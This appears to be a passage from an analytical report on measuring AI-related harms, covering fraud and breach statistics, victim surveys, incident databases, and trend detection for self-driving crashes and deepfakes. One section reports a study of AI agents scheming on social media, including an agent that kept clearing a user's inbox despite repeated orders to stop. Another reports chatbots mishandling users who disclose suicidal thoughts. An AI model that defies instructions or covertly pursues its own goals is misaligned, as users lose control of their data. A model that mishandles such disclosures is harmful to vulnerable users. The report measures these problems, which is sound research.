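The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, runs a broader database called the Consumer Sentinel Network. It received roughly 3 million fraud reports in 2025, up 15% from 2.6 million, according to Crowdfund Insider's *US FTC Reports $15.9 Billion in Consumer Fraud Losses in Past Year* (2026). Reported losses rose 27%, from $12.5 billion to $15.9 billion. Both increases are very close to the FBI's. But AARP, an organisation for older Americans, points out that the two agencies' data overlap, so the FTC figures do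 not independently confirm the FBI's.

Losses in the FTC's data rose by about a quarter in both 2024 and 2025, but for different reasons. In 2024 the number of reports stayed stable, while the share of people who said they had lost money rose by double digits from 27%, according to Finextra's *US consumer fraud losses reach $12.5 billion in 2024*. In 2025 there were more reports, and The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* also mentions a sharp increase in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more.

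The number of reports in the database depends on who contributes to it. According to the FTC, reports come directly from consumers and from police forces, companies, non-profit organisations and the Better Business Bureau, which handles complaints about businesses. There are nearly 180 sources in all. If one more joined and passed on 100,000 complaints a year, the total would rise by about 3%, even if fraud had not increased.

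Estimates of how many victims complain are rough. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the research organisation GovAI, collects several. The head of the FBI's complaint center estimated that 10% to 12% of US victims had complained to it in 2016, though the basis for this figure is unclear. Britain's National Crime Agency estimates that victims report about 14% of frauds, and surveys suggest that businesses report 10% to 18% of cybercrimes.

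When so few victims complain, a small change in the share who do has a large effect on the number of complaints. A rise in that share from 10% to 11.7% could account for the whole 17% increase in complaints to the FBI. Banks might cause such a rise just by telling defrauded customers to file a complaint, and nobody measures the share often enough to rule this out.

A common correction for underreporting is to multiply reported losses by a fixed factor. The Consumer Federation of America estimated that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online crime in 2025, more than seven times what they reported to the FBI, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation's estimate rose 25.8% from 2024, the same increase as in the FBI's own figures. Multiplying every year's losses by the same number doesn't change the trend. Its $6.3 billion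 estimate for AI-enabled fraud is likewise about seven times the FBI's $893 million. Using the same factor assumes that victims who mention AI are as likely to complain as everyone else.

### Counting breaches

Companies have less choice about reporting a data breach. Every US state requires organisations to notify residents whose personal data a breach has exposed. Many states also require a notice to a state official, often only when the breach affects more than a minimum number of people. Avanzi and colleagues used state databases of these notices to measure reporting delays.

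Breach notices are more complete than voluntary complaints because the law requires them, but a change in the law can also change the count. Suppose the number of people affected by a breach follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 1,000 and a sigma of 2. A law that requires notices for breaches affecting at least 500 people covers 64% of breaches. Lowering the threshold to 250 raises that to 76%, which increases the number of notices by 19%. A shorter deadline causes a temporary rise because some notices arrive a quarter earlier. A break-in at one supplier can also require hundreds of its customers to send separate notices, so an analyst has to decide whether to count attacks or affected companies.

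The best-known collection of breaches comes from the telecommunications company Verizon, whose *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 31,000 security incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. More than 22,000 were breaches, which Verizon defines as incidents in which an unauthorised party definitely obtained data. Almost a hundred organisations contribute cases, including forensic investigators, police forces and insurers. Verizon's researchers convert the cases to a common format and drop those with too little detail.

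The previous edition had 12,195 breaches, according to Machine Herald (2026), so the number rose by about 80%. Verizon had recruited more contributors and had begun to collect data in bulk on large extortion and espionage campaigns and on ransomware gangs' activities, and it does not present the rise as a surge in crime. It also cautions that contributors come and go, and that its cases are a convenience sample, meaning whatever cases were available, so they can't be used to infer how likely a company is to suffer a breach.

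Verizon therefore emphasises shares. In its latest data, 31% of breaches began when an attacker exploited a software flaw, up from 20% a year earlier. A share does not depend on the size of the collection, but it can change when the mix of sources changes. Suppose the sources that supplied the earlier 12,195 breaches again found a share of 20%, and new sources added 10,000 breaches with a share of 44%. The overall share would then be 31%, although nothing had changed in the old sources. This is quite possible, because extortion gangs often exploit one flaw in many companies at once. Verizon could show whether it happened by publishing the share for contributors that took part in both years.

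Redefining categories has a similar effect. In Verizon's data, the share of breaches that began with stolen passwords fell from 22% to 13%. Verizon had added pretexting, in which a criminal deceives a victim through a live conversation, to its list of ways a breach can begin, and some cases that it would previously have counted under stolen passwords were counted there instead. Under the old list the share would have been 16%, so the new category accounts for a third of the apparent fall.

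Coalition, NetDiligence and the FBI's complaint center contribute to Verizon's report, so if insurers, the FBI and Verizon all report more of some crime, they may be describing some of the same cases.

### What Verizon found about AI

Verizon's main evidence on AI comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 users it had sanctioned for malicious activity between March 2025 and February 2026, and matched what they did to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The median user sought help with about 15 techniques, and a few users sought help with 40 or 50. Most techniques were familiar. The median one already appeared in 55 known malicious programs or hacking tools, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example. Anthropic put fewer than 1% of the users in its two highest risk categories.

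These data show what attackers asked for, but not whether anyone was harmed as a result. They also cover only users whom one company caught. Anthropic published its own analysis of 832 banned accounts, which it said it had found through automated safeguards and staff investigations. Better detection would increase the number of accounts found even if misuse stayed the same.

Verizon tried to connect misuse with harm. Phishing made up 44% of the break-in techniques these users sought help with, yet it still started 16% of breaches, the same share as a year earlier. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations, though it might be doing so against individuals, whom the report does not cover. But the share would also have stayed at 16% if AI had doubled the number of successful attacks of every kind, including phishing. The total number of breaches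 could reveal such a doubling, but Verizon's total cannot be used for this.

Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), the press release for its Data Breach Investigations Report, states that AI is "fundamentally reshaping the cybersecurity industry" and has cut the time to exploit known flaws from months to hours. The report itself concludes, more cautiously, that AI mostly automates and scales up techniques that defenders already know how to detect. Both documents note that the data predate the more capable models of 2026, so neither conclusion is much evidence about the present.

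### Asking a random sample

In a victim survey, researchers draw a random sample of people or companies and ask each one about recent crimes. The survey includes victims who never told the authorities, so changes in how often victims report crimes do not affect the result. The survey also has a known denominator, which complaint databases lack.

Victim surveys still contain errors because some victims do not know they were defrauded and others forget or misdate the crime. Researchers can rarely check the answers. Technical questions cause misunderstandings, so the US academic survey that Lukosiute and colleagues use described six kinds of crime in plain language to about 10,000 adults. Large official household surveys, such as the Crime Survey for England and Wales, also ask about fraud.

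For businesses, the main British source is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). The government has published the survey every year since 2017, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026), so its record is much longer than that of any count of AI incidents. In interviews between August and December 2025, 43% of businesses and 28% of charities reported a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. According to Solicitors Journal's *Cyber security breaches affecting UK businesses*, these figures were about the same as a year earlier, and the business figure was down from 50% in the 2023/2024 survey.

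The headline figure mostly counts attempts that businesses noticed. In the previous year's survey the share was also 43%, but only 16% of those businesses, or about 7% of all businesses, suffered a negative outcome such as stolen money or lost access to files. If AI made each attack more likely to succeed, the 7% would rise while the 43% stayed the same.

For ransomware, the survey and the other records point in different directions. The survey figures below come from ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'*.

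| Record | Measure of ransomware | Previous year | Latest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Complaints | 3,156 | 3,611 |
| Verizon | Share of breaches | 44% | 48% |
| Coalition | Claims per 100 policyholders | about 0.32 | 0.32 |
| UK breaches survey | Share reporting an attack | 3% | 1% |

These records cover different countries and victims, so all four could be right. But taken alone, Verizon's report suggests that ransomware was spreading, while the British survey suggests that it was declining. The British survey has the advantage of not depending on victims' decisions to complain, but its result rests on only about 20 businesses, 1% of a sample of about 2,000.

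### How large a survey has to be

The usual standard is that a survey should have an 80% chance of detecting a real change, which statisticians call 80% power, and a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none. If the share of victims rises from p₁ to p₂, the number of respondents needed in each wave is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% power. If 4.0% of people are victims of fraud one year and 4.4% the next, the sum in brackets is 0.0805 and the squared difference is 0.000016, so each survey wave needs about 39,000 respondents.

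| Share of victims at the start | Respondents to detect a 10% rise | A 20% rise | A 50% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 2,100 | 530 | 80 |
| 4% | 39,000 | 10,000 | 1,900 |
| 1% | 163,000 | 43,000 | 7,700 |

The previous UK survey included 2,180 businesses, enough to detect a rise in the headline figure from 43% to about 47%. A harm that affects 1% of businesses would have to double before a survey of that size could detect the change. The numbers in the table assume a simple random sample, but many surveys interview people in clusters or weight some answers more than others. If this increases the variance by half, the required sample rises from 39,000 to 59,000.

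Surveys are much worse at measuring costs. In a sample of 2,180 businesses, about 150 suffer a negative outcome. If their costs follow the lognormal distribution used earlier, with a sigma of 2, the standard error of the average cost is about 60% of the average. A single very large company in the sample could determine the result. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that fewer than 80 large businesses provided cost data, and that the "large" category covers businesses with anywhere from 250 to more than 100,000 employees.

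Surveys are also slow. Someone interviewed in August 2025 about the previous 12 months might describe an attack from August 2024, but DSIT didn't publish the results until 30 April 2026. Because each interview covers a whole year, a sudden change looks gradual in the results.

### A baseline for global cybercrime

Lukosiute and colleagues wanted to know how much cybercrime costs now, so that developers and governments could judge what a given increase from AI would mean. They reviewed 27 estimates, taking seven directly from the sources and calculating the other 20 from the sources' data. The estimates ranged from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions.

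Some of the best-known methods of estimating worldwide cybercrime losses give very different results when their assumptions change. Multiplying the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI for 2024 by ten, on the assumption that victims report 10% of losses, and by 3.8 to include the rest of the world gives about $630 billion. If victims reported 90%, the estimate would be $70 billion. Three models that RAND published in 2018 give $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion, the last of which would be about 22% of the world's economic output. Lukosiute and colleagues regard the RAND figures as estimates of what attackers could destroy in theory, because the first two models include no probability that an attack occurs and the third treats unusually costly incidents as typical.

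Their own estimate combines three sources.

| Component | Source | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses' direct losses and response costs | UK breaches survey, scaled to the world | $200 billion |
| Individuals' direct losses | US academic survey from 2020, scaled to the world | $200 billion |
| Additional spending on defence | Half of global spending on cybersecurity | $100 billion |

The first component shows how much scaling is involved. Multiplying the 43% of businesses that had a breach or attack by the 16% of those that had a negative outcome and by the average cost of the worst incident, £8,260, gives about $726 per business. Lukosiute and colleagues multiply this by three to allow for incidents other than the worst, by 1.4 million British businesses, by 1.8 to include the public sector and by 32 to scale from the British economy to the world's. This gives about $176 billion, which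 they round to $200 billion. The factor of three is a judgement. It would be one if only the worst incident were costly, and about 20 if every attack were as bad as the worst.

The study puts the total at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Its outline gives a narrower range, $200 billion to $550 billion. The total leaves out indirect costs such as stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations.

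With a baseline of $500 billion, a 2% increase due to AI would add $10 billion a year. A 20% increase would add $100 billion, enough to reach the damage thresholds that some AI developers have set. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete and ambiguous, and the error bounds on total cost too wide, for such increases to be "directly detectable". If they are right, cybercrime could cross one of these thresholds and no one could tell from the totals.

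### When a biased record can still show a trend

A wide interval around the level of harm does not by itself hide a trend. A bathroom scale that reads 5% too low still shows accurately whether someone has gained 10%. If b is the ratio of recorded to true harm, then

recorded growth = true growth × (b in the second year / b in the first year)

A constant b cancels out whether it is 0.1 or 0.5, so only how much it changes from one year to the next matters.

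GovAI's interval can be used to work out how stable the bias has to be for a 20% rise to be detectable. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion implies a standard deviation of 0.70 in natural logarithms. Two yearly estimates with unrelated errors of that size would differ by chance with a standard deviation of 0.99. A 20% rise adds only 0.18, which is too little to detect, as Lukosiute and colleagues say. But errors in consecutive years are closely related, because an analyst who uses the wrong factor to scale British losses up to the world will use nearly the same wrong factor next year. Detecting a 20% rise with 80% power requires the standard deviation of the change to be at most 0.065, which means the errors must have a correlation of about 0.996.

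This condition is hard to meet, though some records may meet it. If 10% of victims report to a complaint database, a change of one standard deviation could raise that share only to about 10.7%. A 50% rise in crime would be easier to detect, because a change of one standard deviation could then be about 14%, which would raise the share to 11.4%.

GovAI's own total could not show a 20% rise, mainly because the average cost to businesses is based on about 150 incidents and the figure for individuals comes from a summer 2020 survey that someone would have to repeat. The width of the total's interval matters little, since the factors of 3, 1.8 and 32 would largely cancel in a comparison between years. The share of businesses that suffer a negative outcome is easier to track. A survey of about 5,800 businesses per wave, less than three times the size of the British one, would be enough to detect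 a 20% rise from the current 7%. The conclusion of Lukosiute and colleagues therefore holds for total dollars but is too pessimistic for the frequency of crime. Detecting a rise would not show whether AI caused it.

The bias is most likely to be stable when the same organisation collects the same kind of report, on the same form, from the same contributors. Verizon's collection clearly doesn't meet these conditions, and the FTC's may not in years when sources join or leave. The bias is also likely to change less over short periods, because habits of complaining usually shift over years. A jump from one month to the next is therefore better evidence of a change in crime than a slow rise over a decade, unless the jump coincides with a publicity campaign or a new form.

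The overall reporting rate can change when the mix of crimes changes, even if victims of each type of crime report it as often as before. Suppose there are 1,000 frauds of a kind that victims report 5% of the time and 1,000 of a kind they report 15% of the time. The authorities record 50 and 150, or 200 in total. If criminals then shift 200 frauds from the first kind to the second, the authorities record 40 and 180, or 220 in total. That is a 10% rise, although the number of frauds is the same. AI could easily cause such a shift, so analysts should look for trends within each type of crime.

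Surveys can show whether reporting has changed, because interviewers can ask victims whether they complained. But even a big survey gives only a rough estimate. If 4% of 39,000 respondents were victims and 14% of those victims had complained, the survey would include about 1,560 victims and 220 complainants. Comparing two such surveys would measure a change in the share of victims who complained only to within about 17% either way, at 95% confidence. That margin is as large as the increase in complaints to the FBI in 2025, so even surveys of this size could not show whether that increase was real.

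Complaint counts could help detect larger changes. Complaints to the FBI about criminals posing as government officials rose by 87% in 2025, and the reported losses nearly doubled. If reporting alone explained the rise, victims of this crime would have become almost twice as likely to complain in a single year, while complaints of all kinds rose by 17%. The crime probably became more common, unless the FBI changed how it classifies such cases. Only 260 of the 32,424 complaints about this crime mentioned AI.

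## Evidence from public AI incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents include only cases in which someone has said that an AI system was involved, whereas most insurance claims and official complaints do not record whether AI played a part. The databases also cover harms that insurers and police rarely count, including harmful chatbot conversations and crashes of self-driving cars. But they take most of their cases from the news, so their counts depend on what journalists report, and they do not measure how much people use AI.

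### From news story to incident

The AI Incident Database relies on people who submit articles and on human editors who decide what to include. By mid-2026 it listed 1,460 incidents, according to Mengesha and colleagues, and 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of all submissions. A few very active contributors could therefore affect the count by joining or leaving.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to include only specific events in which the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without AI. Editors add later articles about an event to its existing entry, and they record allegations without ruling on whether they are true. The October 2026 edition also lets editors list both a whole campaign, such as a series of scams, and individual incidents within it. The count can therefore rise when editors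 describe the same harm in more detail.

The other main database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is largely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. By mid-2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

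The OECD does not verify the reports. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A death, the lawsuit a year later and the settlement after that could therefore count as three incidents. The OECD adopted its current method in November 2024, and was still re-sorting older cases when it described the change. Until that work is complete, a rise in recorded incidents around that date may come from the new method.

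Duplicates can create a steep trend. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found eight matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained from 2024 and three from 2025.

Some entries describe published reports or statistics rather than specific events. The OECD's *AI-Driven Cybercrime Causes 389% Surge in Ransomware Victims* summarises a threat report by Fortinet, a company that sells security products, and the monitor lists it as one incident. The AI-generated explanation for the listing is that the report documents harm from AI-enabled crime. The monitor also lists *AI-Driven Cyber Attacks Surge Globally, Increasing Harm to Organizations* as one incident, based on a statistic of 1,968 cyberattacks a week. Security companies regularly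 publish such figures, so their claims that AI is increasing crime can themselves raise the incident count.

The AI Incident Database's rule about specific events should exclude most entries like these, but some get in. In the same search for chatbot cases, Mengesha and colleagues found two matches in the database in 2024 and twelve in 2025. Only six of the twelve were individual cases. Three described safety tests and three described general patterns, including an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. When a language model estimated the number of harmful conversations behind the entries, the total rose from two in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025, almost entirely because of two of the reports of general patterns.

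News coverage can also draw on the databases. In early 2026, a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later, a Guardian headline described the post as a study and the fraud as "industrial". Such articles may lead readers to notice and report more cases, and a monitor that collects news may pick up the articles themselves.

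Journalists prefer what is new, so their attention can also fall while harm rises, and the count may then drop. Comparing types of harm does not solve this. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, but a theme can lose share just because another gets more attention.

### Press reports and official collision records

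Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check a press-based count, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision and the miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues took 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, based on 565 articles from July 2014 to February 2025, and compared them with California's collision reports. The comparison runs from January 2019 to February 2025. (The study calls this 85 months, but the dates span 74.)

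The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the official count reached 22. Shifting one series by up to six months raised the correlation to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant, so late reporting does not seem to explain the mismatch. The mean reporting delay of 170 days would still hamper live monitoring, but a few very late articles raise that mean, and the delay curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted implies a median of only about 17 days.

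A low correlation was likely even if journalists picked collisions at random. Suppose there are ten collisions a month on average, with a standard deviation of five, and journalists cover 8% of them. The correlation would be only about 0.4, because chance would largely determine how many collisions made the news each month. The actual figure is well below that, so the way journalists choose collisions probably lowers the correlation too. The two series also cover different events, since the database includes incidents outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision, which Abraham and colleagues do not regard as autonomous.

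They also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", according to the number of incidents and the recent trend. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was therefore

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.06

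This test is somewhat harsh because the database had no incidents in 54% of months, which automatically put those months in a phase that the official series never entered. Agreement therefore could not have exceeded 46%. Still, a database with no incidents in most months is of little use for tracking a danger.

Abraham and colleagues then looked for change-points in both series with PELT, the method that splits a finished series at its most likely breaks.

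| Change-point | Official collisions | Press-based incidents |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Yes | No |
| February 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| December 2021 | Yes | No |
| October 2022 | No | Yes |
| August 2023 | Yes | No |
| November 2024 | Yes | Yes |

The database shows only two of the five official change-points, and those two matches could easily be due to chance. All six dates fall a multiple of five months after January 2019, which suggests that the software considered only every fifth month as a possible break. If so, there were only 14 possible dates, and three breaks placed among them at random would match at least two of the official five about 27% of the time.

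News coverage can push a press-based count in the wrong direction. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in official records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But in the press-based series, average risk was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a burst of news coverage.

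California's mileage reports also make it possible to calculate an incident rate for self-driving cars. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database gained 39 self-driving incidents while companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly number of incidents stayed flat, but the fitted trend shows the rate per mile falling by about half over the four years. Chance would produce a trend at least that strong about 27% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the cars became safer. The evidence is weaker still because the incidents come from several places, while the miles come only from California.

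Mengesha and colleagues used federal crash reports to count crashes of automated vehicles that caused injury or property damage, and found 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that these vehicles drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5. They extrapolated the 2025 mileage from the total published by Waymo, the largest operator, assuming that Waymo accounts for about 58% of all miles, the average of two estimates. Using either estimate alone would give 137 or 234 million miles, and the crash rate would still fall, to 7.5 or 4.4.

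Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts have to interpret the press-based data. They read the articles and identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first reported incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. These readings are sensible, and articles contain details that a count leaves out. But they had also compared the database with the official record, so this was not a blind test of what experts could learn from the news alone.

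### Did deepfake risk rise before the count did?

There is no official record of deepfake incidents, so Abraham and colleagues tried to correct the press-based count for exposure and media attention. The count covered 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Their proxy for exposure was GitHub stars (bookmarks that users give to software projects) for eight popular deepfake tools, and they halved the weight of each star every 24 months. Their proxy for attention was Google searches for "deepfake".

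PELT placed a break in the adjusted series in March 2022, after which risk stayed high for 43 months. The unadjusted count surged only in 2023. Abraham and colleagues infer that the underlying danger changed about a year before the count showed it. If they are right, the adjustment would provide valuable early warning, but the finding is weak.

They found the break in hindsight, using data up to September 2025. The increase was small at first, from about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month in the database before October 2021 to 0.7 from then until the end of 2022. At those rates, a cumulative sum test that gives one false alarm in ten years would take about a year to detect the change. By then the count had jumped to almost seven a month, which would have set off an alarm at once.

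The study links the March 2022 break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both appear to date from 2023, after the break. The study's appendix refers to Roop's "2023 viral explosion".

The date of the break depends on the settings as well.

| Version of the analysis | Start of the high-risk period |
|---|---|
| Main version, with three segments | March 2022 |
| Exposure half-life of 6 or 12 months | February 2022 |
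| Rerun with the original half-life of 24 months | September 2021 |
| Version with five segments | January 2023 |

Abraham and colleagues prefer three segments because that result holds over the widest range of penalties, and they note that every version shows a move from low to high risk. But with five segments there is no early warning, because the high-risk period begins in the same month as the surge in the raw count. The five-segment version also casts doubt on their description of the change as irreversible, because adjusted risk returned almost to its long-run average in February 2025, even though the database was recording 13.2 incidents a month, more than ever before.

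Risk appears to fall in 2025 because the eight tools had collected many more stars, so the result depends heavily on the choice of stars as a proxy. Anyone can star a tool without using it, let alone using it for fraud. The measure also excludes criminals who pay for a commercial voice-cloning service.

The adjustment for attention is just as uncertain. When searches for "deepfake" rose by one standard deviation, incidents rose by an estimated 88%, but the 95% interval ranges from a 15% fall to roughly a fourfold increase. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that no such adjustment can fully separate the spread of deepfakes from how closely people watch for them.

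Statistical tests can also produce significant results from the early data, which contain very few cases. The study reports that risk fell significantly after TikTok updated its policy in August 2020, and cites this as evidence that action by platforms can work. It compared the three months before the update with the three months after. At 0.2 to 0.3 incidents a month, each of those periods would typically contain one incident or none.

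The evidence for the 2023 surge is much stronger. An increase from less than one incident a month to almost seven is far too large to be due to chance, and since 2021 half of the reports have appeared within a day of the incident. A press-based count can therefore reveal a very large change quickly, but it cannot show how much of the 2023 increase was due to more deepfakes and how much to the public's sudden interest in generative AI.

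### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues use incident databases mainly to set a minimum for the amount of harm. For their best estimate, they prefer official records, then combinations of partial sources, then expert judgement. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, they give no estimate.

Each estimate of harm or exposure has an uncertainty factor. A factor of two means a 95% chance that the true value lies between half and double the estimate. A simulation then draws thousands of possible values and counts how often each combination of trends occurs. Besides "escalating" and "mitigating", a harm can be "concentrating", when exposure falls but the rate of harm rises, or "receding", when both fall.

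Their main example is conversations in which US users tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Exposure is the number of such conversations, and harm is the number in which the chatbot encourages suicide or self-harm, or fails to discourage it. They estimated that weekly US chatbot users grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, and applied OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. From OpenAI's tests, they inferred that about 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

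| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with an undesirable response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with an undesirable response | 60% | 33% | 0.55 times |

The simulation gave 59% to "mitigating", 32% to "unclassifiable" and 10% to "escalating". With the study's uncertainty factors, the rate of harm fell in about 82% of draws and rose in about 14%. The procedure deliberately shifts weight to "unclassifiable" when the direction of a trend is in doubt, so the 59% is not the probability that the rate fell. Even if "mitigating" is the right label, the number of harmful conversations grew by two-thirds.

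The label depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests of its own models in deliberately difficult conversations. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesirable responses, so an error in the number of users affects both harm and exposure and largely cancels out of the rate. If other companies' chatbots, which account for roughly a third of all use, had not improved, the undesirable share would have fallen only to about 42%, an improvement about two-thirds as large as the table suggests. An undesirable response is also not an injury, so these figures don't show whether suicides or self-harm became more or less common.

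Mengesha and colleagues could not get an answer with this method for cyberattacks or deepfake scams. For cyberattacks, they asked how many large financial companies suffered data breaches because of attacks that used AI. In Verizon's data, breaches at financial companies known to have at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches in the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. But 892 of those 1,300 breaches involved companies of unknown size, so the fall may be due to missing data. No source recorded which breaches involved AI. Exposure was even harder to estimate, because companies rarely disclose attacks that fail. Breaches made up 96% of the incidents that Verizon recorded at the large financial companies, probably because these companies deal with most other attacks privately.

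For deepfake investment scams, Mengesha and colleagues used complaints to the FBI about investment fraud, which rose by about half from 2024 to 2025. The FBI labelled AI only in 2025, so it was unclear how many of the 2024 complaints involved deepfakes. No one counts the scam attempts people receive, and the choice of exposure measure could reverse the conclusion. Measured against the number of US adults who use the internet, which has barely changed from about 249 million, harm per person rose by half. But Mengesha and colleagues also cite an industry figure showing that detected deepfakes grew fourfold in a year. If scam attempts grew that fast, harm per attempt fell by more than 60%.

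The same difficulty arises with most deliberate misuse, because criminals do not report their attempts the way car companies can report miles driven or chatbot developers can count conversations. The framework therefore works best for accidents and product failures, and worst for fraud and cybercrime, which make up most of the recorded losses.

### AI agents and social media

Social media can reveal incidents that the press ignores. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for signs of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developers do not share. They also counted related behaviour, such as ignoring a direct instruction. In one case an AI agent, which carries out tasks on its own, kept clearing a user's inbox despite several commands to stop.

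Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected 3.4 million posts that mentioned both AI and a problem and included an image or a link to a chat. A language model reduced these to 183,420, and a stronger model scored the strength of the evidence in each from 0 to 9. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026 with a score of at least five. To control for rising attention, they compared the growth in incidents with the growth in two kinds of posts.

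| Measure | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents with credible evidence | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Negative posts about AI in general | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

If incidents had grown only as fast as posts about scheming, there would have been about 110 in the last month, not 319. Chance cannot explain the rise from 65 to 319 either, because the gap would be about four standard errors even if incidents arrived in clusters of ten. A constant error rate in the scoring model would not explain the rise, because false incidents would then have grown only 1.7 times, as the posts did.

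The comparison controls for how much people talk about the subject, but not for how good their evidence is. Programmers who use AI agents all day may post clearer screenshots than chatbot users do. Small changes in the quality of evidence could greatly change the number of incidents counted, because 516 of the 698 scored exactly five, the minimum for inclusion. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also warn that some apparent scheming may be ordinary error, such as a misunderstood instruction.

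More use of AI agents is another likely cause. Several popular agents came out during those five months, including the open-source OpenClaw and new versions of OpenAI's Codex. Relative to posts about scheming, incidents grew about 2.9 times. If people were giving agents three times as many tasks by March, incidents could have grown that much without agents becoming more likely to misbehave on any one task.

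Even so, this method detected a change that a count based on press reports would probably have missed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of their cases. Most of their cases did limited or reversible damage and so made no news. Posts can also appear within minutes of an incident. To turn the number of cases into a rate, researchers would need to know how many tasks people gave to AI agents each month. The companies that run the models could estimate this from their own records.

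## Separating AI's effect from other causes

Even a complete count of cases involving AI would not show how much harm AI causes, because criminals might have taken some of the money without it. The FBI's label shows only that a complaint referred to AI, but a regulator needs to know how much less harm there would have been without AI.

### The attributable fraction

Epidemiologists call the share of harm that would not have occurred without a given cause the attributable fraction. For AI it is

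attributable fraction = p × (1 − 1/RR)

where p is the share of losses in which AI played a part and RR, the relative risk, is the factor by which AI raises losses in those cases. If criminals with AI take $110 for every $100 they would have taken without it, RR is 1.1. Victims would have lost $100 of each $110 anyway, so AI caused the other $10, or 9%. Multiplying by p gives AI's share of all losses.

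Complaints with the FBI's AI label accounted for $893 million of reported losses in 2025, or 4.3%. If victims notice AI in only one case in ten, AI was present in about 43% of losses. If it also increased losses from those frauds by 10%, it would have caused 3.9% of all losses, or about $810 million. The two dollar figures would be close only because two large errors cancel. The labeled total leaves out most frauds that involved AI, but it includes the whole loss from each labeled fraud rather than just the part caused by AI.

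The table shows AI's share of all losses under other assumptions.

| Victims notice AI in | AI present in | RR of 1.1 | RR of 1.5 | RR of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 4.3% of losses | 0.4% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| One case in two | 8.6% | 0.8% | 2.9% | 4.3% |
| One case in ten | 43% | 3.9% | 14% | 21% |
| One case in 20 | 86% | 7.8% | 29% | 43% |

The label is consistent with AI having caused anywhere from about $80 million to $8.9 billion of losses in 2025. Past totals narrow this range only a little. If AI caused 43% of losses that year, the top of the range, losses without it would have been about $12 billion, slightly below the 2023 total. That is hard to believe if other causes were also increasing fraud, but not impossible.

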